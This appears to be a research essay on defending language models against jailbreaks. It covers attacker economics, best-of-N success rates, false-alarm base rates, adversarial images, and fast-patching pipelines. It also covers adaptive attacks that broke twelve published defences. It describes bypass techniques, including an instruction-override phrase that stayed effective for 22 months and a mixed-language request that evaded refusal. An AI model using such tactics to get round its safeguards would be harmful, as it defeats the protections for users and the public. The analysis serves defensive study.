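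Finding a jailbreak is expensive, but using it again costs almost nothing. This makes the economics different from spam, where a spammer has to deliver every message. The attacker's profit is roughly:

profit = income per use × uses before the developer fixes it − cost of finding it

Suppose a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find, earns the attacker $10 per use, and is used 100 times a day. If the developer fixes it after three days, the attacker loses $2,000. If the fix takes 30 days, the attacker makes $25,000. So a developer can make jailbreaks unprofitable by fixing them quickly, even if they are no harder to find. Monitoring helps because the attacker needs heavy use to make money, and heavy use is more likely to attract attention.

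A developer can also buy jailbreaks by offering a bounty, which pays the finder legally and lets the developer fix the problem before anyone exploits it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000. In the example above, that maximum would exceed the illegal income if the finder expected a fix in less than 15 days, but not if the finder expected it to take 30. A finder who dislikes the risk of prison might accept less.

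Nobody won Anthropic's full prize, but that doesn't show that finding a universal jailbreak takes more than $15,000 worth of work. If one person had won it, the prize would have averaged about $5 for each hour the participants spent. Many probably took part for the challenge, and people who could expect a reliable income from the same work might have tried harder.

Open-weight models also limit what a jailbreak is worth. Few criminals will pay to jailbreak a well-defended commercial model if an open-weight one is good enough, and some open-weight models are much easier to jailbreak. A developer that makes its own model expensive to attack may therefore send many attackers elsewhere, just as Storm could do without Gmail's users. This still does some good if the open-weight models are less capable, because the attackers get worse help.

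### Attackers who sell something

Payment interventions could work against people who sell access to models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported that attackers use illegal resellers, so a market of some kind exists. A developer could buy access from a reseller and report the account that received the money, as companies did to fight counterfeit software. It could also send a distinctive request through the reseller and search its own records for that request to find the account the reseller was using to reach the model. The developer would have to keep reporting payment accounts, since occasional complaints did little to stop the drug sellers. If the resellers take only cryptocurrency, there may be no bank to complain to.

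Other criminals use a jailbroken model to make things they can profit from, such as fake shops or phishing emails. Banks and card networks can disrupt these businesses without knowing that a model was involved, let alone whether the jailbreak was in a picture or a recording. But AI may make the businesses harder to ruin. If model-written spam persuades twice as many people to buy, a million messages will earn $16 instead of $8, and filters will have to block half of the messages that now get through to bring the income back to $8.

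Someone who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity or to plan an attack has no sales to disrupt. Making jailbreaks harder to find may still deter a hobbyist with one free evening, but it will do much less to deter a government that can pay a team of experts for a year.

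## The case that spam and malware are poor guides

Spam filters and antivirus products succeeded by keeping losses low enough for people to go on using email and downloading software, though they never stopped every attack. Critics of the comparison think some attacks on AI models call for a higher standard. They also think the old defenses would work less well against jailbreaks, because jailbreakers have different aims and tools from spammers and malware authors and make up a much smaller share of traffic.

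### When one success is enough

A spam message that gets past a filter does almost no harm. The pharmacy spammers that Kanich and colleagues studied had to send a million messages to earn about $8. But if a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, that one miss could be a disaster, however many other attempts the developer blocked. Malware is a closer match, since one infected computer can spread a virus to a whole network.

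Defenders of the comparison can reply that one answer is rarely enough for a serious attack. The attacker probably needs many correct answers, and jailbreaks are unreliable. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) resubmitted prompts that had already worked and got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tests how dependable a jailbreak is using pᵏ, the chance that k tries in a row all succeed if each succeeds with probability p. With p at 20%, an attacker who needs ten answers and gets one try at each has about one chance in 10 million of getting them all.

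That reply is weaker if the attacker can keep trying. With up to 20 tries at each of the ten questions, the chance of getting all ten answers rises to about 89%. The attacker still has to recognize which answers are correct. An expert often could, but a novice, who needs the model's help most, might not be able to.

### How success grows with repeated tries

The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

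1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a defense stops 99% of tries. If the developer bans an attacker's account after 20 tries, the attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 tries, the chance is about 95%.

This formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that these assumptions may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests of different difficulty. If 1% of requests always work and the other 99% never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but repeating a request 300 times doesn't improve its chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, would do better than the formula predicts. New accounts also help the attacker, since 15 accounts with 20 tries each bring the total back to 300.

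Hughes and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on models from 2024. Software sent varied versions of 159 harmful requests, and people checked the answers that a classifier flagged as harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once, with up to 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
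| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

A single plain-text attempt succeeded for only 0.6% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Testing each request only once can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Images were less effective than text on every model, even with the same number of tries.

The results also show that real tries are far from independent. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of the text requests had succeeded after 100 tries. If every request had the same chance on every try, more than 99% would have succeeded after 1,000, but 22% still had not succeeded after 10,000.

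Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, accounted for these differences between requests. They tested three text attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and after 1,000 tries between 72% and almost 100% of requests had succeeded, depending on the attack and the judge. In their model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N tries falls roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on the attack, the target and the judge. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value.

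Researchers used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying a simple formula to each request separately gave an error of 12 points, because it assumed that any request that had failed all 100 tries would never succeed. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the 15th, so a single-try test can rank attacks in the wrong order.

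Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that α is constant. In his model, α rises slowly with the number of tries. He tested the model on small open-weight models with up to 10,000 tries. If he is right, a forecast that holds α constant will underestimate what a very persistent attacker can do.

Some of the growth may only reflect lenient judging. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an old open-weight model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each without disguising them. On a single try, none succeeded. After 100 tries, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted every request as successful, but a stricter judge counted half. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries, just as an attacker's chances do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, over 100 tries it will wrongly count about 63% of requests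 as jailbroken.

### When no victim complains

Gmail's filter learned from people who clicked "Report Spam", but a jailbreaker who gets a harmful answer wanted it and won't report it. This makes it hard for the developer to measure how often its classifier misses attacks in real traffic, or to collect examples of the ones it misses.

A developer can keep both users' requests and the model's answers, so when it learns of a new attack, it can search old conversations for earlier uses. Paid testers can also report misses, as Anthropic's did. Some jailbreaks lead to complaints from victims, such as someone who loses money to a fake shop that a model helped to build. But the victim is unlikely to know that a model was involved, and nobody complains about dangerous information that the user hasn't acted on yet.

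Searching old conversations has a problem of its own, which is that almost everything the search turns up may be harmless.

### Why nearly every alarm could be false

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The table compares how it would do on email, where half the messages are spam, and on a model that receives 100 attacks among 10 million requests.

| | Email | AI model |
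|---|---|---|
| Messages or requests | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Attacks | 500 | 100 |
| Attacks caught | 475 | 95 |
| Harmless items flagged | 0.5 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.9% | 0.94% |

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate is different. In general:

share of alarms that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks caught, and f is the false positive rate. Catching every attack would barely help the AI developer, because only 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be correct, still less than 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

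Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even if the software flagged all 20, it could flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

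Axelsson also worried about the people who answer the alarms. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Burglars have long exploited this distrust by tampering with an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false ones. More than 20 years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the problem remained and that people still didn't appreciate how low a false alarm rate has to be.

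How much false alarms matter for AI models depends on what happens after them. If the model declines to answer, 10,000 wrongful refusals among 10 million requests may be tolerable, and nobody has to investigate them. Banning 10,000 innocent customers or reporting them to the police would be much worse.

A developer can also wait for more evidence before acting against an account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules based on waiting times. A harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance of setting off the filter described above at least once, but less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of setting it off three times. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, which they probably aren't for a chemistry student.

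Another option is to have a language model check the alarms before people see them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this for network break-ins, using Google's Gemini. Fixed rules decided which alarms Gemini could dismiss. The system caught 61% of the attacks while producing 5.8 false positives a day. In a second set of test environments, it caught 57%. A person could easily check six false alarms a day, but the system kept the number that low by missing about two attacks in five.

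### How activation detectors did on real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that detectors that use a model's internal activations face the same problem. They tested four such detectors on four older open-weight models, with twelve kinds of published text jailbreak.

A detector gives each prompt a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which it raises an alarm. The researchers first set the threshold so that 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts would raise an alarm, then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. The table shows the results for a detector called MTK. The last two columns show the average share of attacks it caught after the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts.

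| Model | False positives on real prompts, aiming for 5% | Attacks caught after resetting to 5% | Attacks caught after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

So a developer who had tuned MTK on tidy example prompts would have flagged two to five times as many real users as intended. Most of the other detectors had the same problem. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of harmless prompts, no activation detector caught more than 41.6% of the attacks on average. On the hypothetical traffic above, the best detector would catch about 42 of the 100 attacks and flag 100,000 harmless requests, roughly 2,400 false alarms for each attack caught.

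Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. MTK's average AUROC was high, above 0.9 on all four models. For one kind of attack on Llama 3 it was 0.918, yet MTK caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the 5% setting. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost none scored as high as the top 5%, which was the level needed for MTK to flag them.

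Changing the detector's reference examples could fix a gap like this, but sometimes made the detector worse on other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling the missed attack, MTK caught all of those attacks on Llama 3, but its average on the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced that average from 47% to less than 10%.

These results are much worse than those for Anthropic's probe, which missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks when it blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's probe covers a narrow range of weapons topics and was scored on whole exchanges, while Tehabsim and colleagues tried to detect jailbreaks on any topic from the prompt alone. Many of the attacks their detectors missed may also have been harmless. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful and found that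 only three gave help someone could act on. On the other hand, nobody in the study tried to evade the detectors, as a real attacker might.

### Models that nobody supervises

Most of the methods developers have borrowed from spam and malware defense need a provider who can see the traffic. They don't work on an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, and the developer can't fix a jailbreak in copies people have already downloaded.

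However, spammers also ran whatever software they liked, and defenders worked on mail servers, in banks and on victims' machines. Those defenses still work when an open-weight model has written the phishing email or the malware. They don't help when the harm comes from information the model gives an attacker, because nothing reaches the victim until the attack itself. Even then, there is some protection outside the model. For example, a chemical supplier can ask why a stranger wants a restricted ingredient.

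Open-weight models also help people attack models that do have a provider. Nie and colleagues made their misleading pictures using only freely downloadable image encoders, without querying the commercial models. A developer can't prevent this preparation by keeping its own model private, and it won't see any failed attempts before the finished picture arrives.

### Attackers who want no profit

Payment interventions can't stop a jailbreaker who has nothing to sell, and the cost of trying probably won't either. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run of up to 100 tries per request, and half of their requests succeeded on GPT-4o.

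Early virus writers also seem to have lacked a profit motive, since they shared their mutation engines. Generic decryption brought their viruses under control without reducing anyone's profits. The history of polymorphic viruses is therefore still a useful guide to attackers who aren't seeking profit, even though economic interventions are a poor one. Neither the history of spam nor that of malware is much help in predicting an attacker who would spend years and a large budget to succeed once.

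### Small changes to images

Images optimized to jailbreak a model have no close counterpart in spam. The noise spammers added to their messages put customers off and gave filters something to detect, but the changes to an optimized image can be too small for a person to notice.

Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2014. The defense they have studied most is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data and helps, but not enough. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models hardened this way with ordinary ones. One of its tests uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most robust model on that test classified 93.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75.3% of the attacked ones. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of the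 unaltered pictures correctly, so hardening also reduced accuracy on pictures that hadn't been attacked.

Models are harder to protect when the pictures are more realistic. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four strong hardened models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The models correctly classified about 71–80% of unaltered photographs and 42–62% of attacked ones, even though the attacker could change each color value only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 test.

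Hardened models also still classify some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of their models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Another 17 hardened models, which weren't used to make the images, matched a person's choice 67% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81% of the time. This suggests that training a model to withstand small changes doesn't remove the larger differences between models and people, which an attacker could use instead.

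Developers of private models could once reply, with good reason, that jailbreak images rarely transferred between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found little transfer even between models that shared an image encoder or a language model. That reply became weaker when *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reported success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on closed commercial models. A GPT model scored those attacks. Pixel changes were only one part of them, so the images alone may be less effective than these rates suggest.

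Attacks that make a model misread a picture have improved faster. Nie and colleagues tested three attack methods on ten commercial models, using the same downloadable encoders for each. The two earlier methods misled the models 36% and 44% of the time on average, and the new one did so 77% of the time. Giving the models more time to reason didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the errors worse.

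Defenders show some signs of progress. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks that alter pictures and captions to mislead small OpenAI models about whether the two match. One existing attack worked about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but 33% of the time on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Those rates are still high, and a newer attack might raise them again.

An output classifier can still catch a jailbreak that begins with an optimized image. But if the attacker only wants the model to misread a picture, the answer may contain nothing harmful for the classifier to detect. Nie and colleagues used their method to get unsafe images past content moderation, where the only sign of the attack was that the images were wrongly judged safe.

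## Whether defenders can adapt faster than attackers

A defense that misses a new attack can still be useful if the defender updates it before many people use the attack. Antivirus companies have worked this way for decades. Two papers from 2025 draw on the history of computer security and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI developers can do the same.

### The case against patching

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers will keep losing to attackers. Someone finds a jailbreak, the developer trains the model to refuse it, and someone finds another. New jailbreaks are easy to find, and even bloggers keep lists of ones that work. Defenses take much more effort and often stop only the attack the developer had in mind.

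The closest parallel to jailbreaks is memory corruption. A mistake in a program written in C, for example, can let an attacker write data where it doesn't belong, and sometimes take over the computer. Programmers have been patching these mistakes for decades, yet memory errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting remedy is to use a language such as Rust, which prevents them by design. A language model has a similar weakness, because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence with no firm boundary between them.

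Williams-King and colleagues report that a short phrase telling a model to ignore its previous instructions worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They also found that GPT-4o refused to answer a question about breaking into a car when asked in English or in Japanese, but answered when asked in Japanese to reply in English. They suspect that the refusal training covered each language but not the combination, much as it may cover typed requests but not pictures.

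The fix took 22 months, but a faster one might have worked. OpenAI may not have considered the problem urgent, because the phrase mainly let users override instructions that a business had given its chatbot.

Williams-King and colleagues want developers to design models for safety from the start, with mathematical guarantees where possible. In one proposal, an AI would have to supply a proof that an action is harmless, and simple software would check the proof. They acknowledge that such a proof would have to cover things like human intentions, which are very hard to define.

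Some agents already have safety built into their design. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, blocks planted instructions with rules about where data came from, but agents using it complete fewer tasks, and it doesn't address jailbreaks. Rules about where data came from are much easier to write than a rule about which answers are dangerous.

### The case for working like an antivirus company

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model*, agree that nobody can prevent every new attack. They work at Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, and they conclude that a defender should concentrate on responding quickly. The aim is to block an attack before it becomes common enough to affect many customers. Their system works as follows:

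1. Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports.
2. The software scores each threat and sends the most serious ones to an analyst.
3. If the attack has a recognizable pattern, the analyst writes a signature for it using YARA, a tool originally made for identifying malware.
4. The company checks the signature against a large store of prompts, to see whether it would block legitimate ones, and then releases it to customers in stages.
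5. Other software generates examples of the attack, which the company uses to retrain its classifiers.

The priority score runs from 0 to 5:

priority = (T + ½M + S + ½E) ÷ 3

Here T is the importance of the attack technique, M is the importance of the models it affects, S is the credibility of the source, and E reflects how easy the attack is to carry out and how readily the company can build a defense. Suppose a technique scores 5 for T, 4 for M and 5 for E. If it comes from a highly credible source, its priority is about 4.8. If it comes from an unreviewed research paper with a credibility of 2, its priority is 3.8. The lower priority keeps analysts from spending time on theoretical attacks, but it could delay the response to a real attack that first appears in such a paper.

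Signatures are the quickest part of the system to update. A new classifier takes days to weeks to release, because a bad update could block customers' legitimate work, as updates from several security companies have done. The new classifier first runs in "shadow mode", in which it classifies requests but its results have no effect.

Swanda and colleagues say that use by businesses has shown the system to be effective, but they don't report how many attacks it blocks or how long a signature takes to reach customers. The paper therefore shows that a company can organize its work this way, but not that doing so keeps it ahead of attackers. Text signatures are also limited against cross-modal attacks because they can't match words in a picture unless other software extracts them first.

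### What set the pace in spam and malware

SpamAssassin was free, so spammers could run it privately and keep changing a message until it passed. Edge (2006), in *Fighting image spam*, concluded from spammers' latest images that they were doing this, since the images seemed designed to avoid SpamAssassin's existing rules. He expected them to test against its new image plug-ins too. A developer of one plug-in replied that his team tried to keep the plug-in's workings secret, but that this wouldn't work forever.

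Malware authors have long tested their programs against antivirus products, and the Russian espionage group that Anthropic described had AI agents run these tests.

Once an attack was released, however, defenders had the advantage. A spam campaign sends the same message to millions of people, and some of them report it. SpamAssassin's lookups used those reports, so one recipient's complaint could protect others. Repetition also helped the image plug-in, whose developer said a new hashing system caught up to 40% of image spam by recognizing pictures the plug-in had already identified, without reading them again.

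Antivirus companies could also learn from one another's detections. VirusTotal, for example, runs a submitted file through many antivirus products and shows which ones flag it. The companies then sent new signatures to customers through automatic updates.

### How quickly malware classifiers go out of date

Learned classifiers were supposed to reduce the need for constant updates by recognizing previously unseen malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false positives.

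Researchers often test a malware classifier by shuffling all their data and holding some of it back. The training data then includes malware from the same period as the test data, or later, which a real defender could never have. The classifiers Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 when tested this way. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

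Updating the classifiers every month recovered much of the loss. The table shows the results of adding either all the new apps to the training data or only those classified with the least confidence. The scores are roughly averages over the two years.

| Apps added each month | Apps to label over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The 1% it was least sure about | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
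| The 10% it was least sure about | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labeling every app would take 900 days, longer than the two years the apps covered. Labeling the most uncertain 10% would take 90 days and give nearly the same result. How fast defenders can adapt therefore depends heavily on which examples they choose to label. But even complete retraining didn't restore either classifier's original score, and the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

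A defender can also have the classifier set aside apps it can't judge reliably. A system called Transcend did this, and Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, improved it. When the classifier labels an app, the system checks how unusual the app is for that class:

p = earlier apps in the class that are at least as unusual ÷ all earlier apps in the class

If the classifier labels an app harmless, but only two of 100 earlier harmless apps were at least as unusual, p is 0.02. The system sets the app aside for an expert if p is below a chosen threshold.

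Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. Without updates, it became worse than random guessing in less than a year. Two versions of Transcend's successor, which sets some apps aside instead of judging them, kept Drebin's F1 on the remaining apps above 0.8 for two years. The system set aside about 26 apps a day, which one company could check by hand, although a large app store would have many more apps than this sample. The original Transcend's test overstated its performance because it combined two very different collections of apps, which made the new malware easier to spot.

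An app store can hold a doubtful app for a day, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds. The chatbot's developer would have to either refuse unusual requests, which would annoy people whose questions are harmless, or answer them and check later.

A jailbreak classifier can also fail much more suddenly than these averages suggest. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama Guard 100 unsafe requests, and it blocked 72. When they disguised the same requests in three ways it hadn't seen in training, it blocked 50, 20 and 12. The jailbreak classifier that Piet and colleagues tested got worse much more gradually over nine months. A classifier may work well for months and then miss most uses of a new technique on the day it appears.

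### What each side learns about a model

An attacker can test an open-weight model or classifier on their own computer as often as they like, just as spammers could test SpamAssassin. With a commercial model, every attempt goes through an account and leaves a record. The attacker learns from each refusal that a version failed, and may be able to tell from the wording or timing whether the model or a separate filter stopped it. If a filter also returns a numerical score, the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the filter still blocks the request.

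Attackers also do better when they know how a defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, which looks for prompt injection by running an agent a second time without the user's real request. Automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its design. Keeping the design secret helped somewhat, but not enough to make the defense reliable.

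The provider can see every attempt in its logs, but most of what a filter flags there may be harmless, and jailbreakers don't report their own successes. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor searches its traffic for harmful topics its filter doesn't cover. Software turns each conversation into a vector and compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

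novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the ten examples

The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data and groups similar ones. Staff review a group once it has at least 30 members. This should work well against a popular new kind of abuse, but a careful attacker who sends five requests might never appear in a group.

The search is also designed for new topics rather than new jailbreak techniques. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable, so Sangfor's staff collect them from customers, their own tests, research papers and online forums. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that automates part of this work by regularly searching for new jailbreak datasets and papers. Neither approach will find a technique that its inventor keeps secret, unless someone notices it in use.

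### How long a fix takes

Sangfor used to take a few days to a couple of weeks to fix each new weakness, and could handle three or four a month. Since April 2026, AI agents have done most of this work. After staff confirm a threat, the agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the filter and test it. Ming and colleagues report that this takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human effort, compared with 40–90 hours manually. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over.

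The agents write harmless examples as well as harmful ones. One jailbreak rewrote requests in classical Chinese, so the agents also rewrote harmless requests that way. Otherwise, the filter might have learned to block anyone who wrote in classical Chinese.

These are the best published figures on the speed of fixes, but Sangfor is reporting on its own product and decides when a threat counts as fixed. The process also begins only when staff confirm a threat, so a jailbreak that people had already been using for ten days would have worked for about 11 days in total. The system handles only text, so its speed on cross-modal attacks is unknown.

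AI developers that run their own models can protect all their users as soon as they change a filter, whereas the old antivirus companies had to get each update onto every customer's computer. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage, since an attacker running their own copy won't install the fix.

### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer could learn from a single jailbreak. They used six kinds of text attack on three models, each with a filter that checked the user's request. For each kind of attack, they took one successful example and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations with different harmful goals. They then retrained the filter on the imitations and ordinary requests.

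Retraining the filter cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. In one test of unseen variants, the filter learned from requests in two kinds of code and had to recognize requests in a third. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose only slightly. Adding imitations of the original examples to the training data lowered the average attack success rate to 1.3%, compared with about 12% when the filter was retrained on the original examples alone.

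The researchers also had a language model write text patterns, similar to traditional signatures, for blocking the attacks. These worked well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against the variants. Cisco's plan to release a signature first and a retrained classifier later fits this result, because the signature gains some time but probably won't stop people who adapt the attack.

A 15-fold reduction offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If one attempt in ten worked before the fix, one in 150 would work afterward, and software can make 150 attempts quickly. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody was studying the retrained filter to find what it still missed. They also assumed that the developer could recognize a harmful answer after the user had received it, and they acknowledge that responding quickly isn't enough if a single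 answer could cause great harm.

Yang and colleagues designed a filter to work without someone having to find the first example. It looks for requests unlike those in its training data and updates itself when it finds one. It reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the slowest case took 38. Ming and colleagues point out that this approach can miss harmful requests that look ordinary.

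### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses against text jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defenses, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. All 12 failed the new tests, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of the adapted attacks |
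|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | More than 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks for planted instructions | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden checks for planted instructions | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

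Some of the defenses did much worse against the new attacks. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, for example, was 2%, but the new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the defenses and tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that another published defense also failed to stop all the attacks designed to beat it.

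The defenses trained on known attacks failed, which counts against rapid response because it also trains on known attacks and imitations of them. Nasr and colleagues compare this failure with earlier research on image classifiers, in which training on a fixed set of attacks failed and only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful protection. The 12 defenses did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or agent designs such as FIDES.

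However, the 12 defenses stayed the same while the attackers worked. A developer with good monitoring might have noticed the attempts and changed the filter or banned the accounts. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much work it took. Their results are strong evidence against trusting a fixed defense. They do much less to settle the dispute between the two 2025 papers, since Swanda and colleagues already assume that attackers will get past any fixed defense.

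*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a self-improving attack model succeeded 79–82% of the time against three multimodal models, up to 24.1 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

If attackers always look for a new jailbreak once the old one stops working, the share of time in which they have one is:

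share of time = F ÷ (F + A)

How often attackers have a working jailbreak depends on how long defenders take to fix each one after its first use, and how long attackers then need to find another. If both take a day, attackers have a working jailbreak half the time. If the fix takes a day and the next jailbreak takes nine days, they have one 10% of the time. But if the fix takes a day and the next jailbreak takes an hour, they have one 96% of the time, and cutting the fix to an hour would only bring that down to 50%.

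Developers could measure F by searching their logs for the first use of each jailbreak they fix. If they measure only from when staff confirm the problem, they leave out the time before anyone noticed it, which may be the longest part. The median would also hide the worst cases, so developers should report how many jailbreaks went unfixed for more than a month.

A quick fix helps little if a small change to the jailbreak gets around it. After each fix, people who didn't build it should write variants of the jailbreak and report what share the fix stops. They should be able to see how the system responds as they write the variants, which wasn't possible in Peng and colleagues' test because the variants were set in advance. For a multimodal model, the variants should include the same request typed, spoken, drawn in a picture, and split between a picture and text. The testers should also send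 harmless requests in the same forms to measure false positives.

The hardest quantity to measure is how much effort attackers need after each fix. A developer could pay a group of testers to find a jailbreak, fix it, and have them try again, for perhaps ten rounds. Testers get better with practice, so a new group should join in the later rounds for comparison. If a jailbreak takes five hours to find in the first round and 100 in the tenth, the fixes are making jailbreaks harder to find, as Swanda and colleagues would hope. If it still takes five hours, Williams-King and colleagues are right that patching is a losing strategy.

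Anthropic's tests of successive classifiers come closest to this, but testers found too few serious jailbreaks in the later designs for a reliable comparison, and Anthropic counted attempts instead of effort. A better test would record both working hours for people and computing costs for automated attackers, because a fix that takes a skilled person another week to get around might cost an automated attacker only a few dollars.
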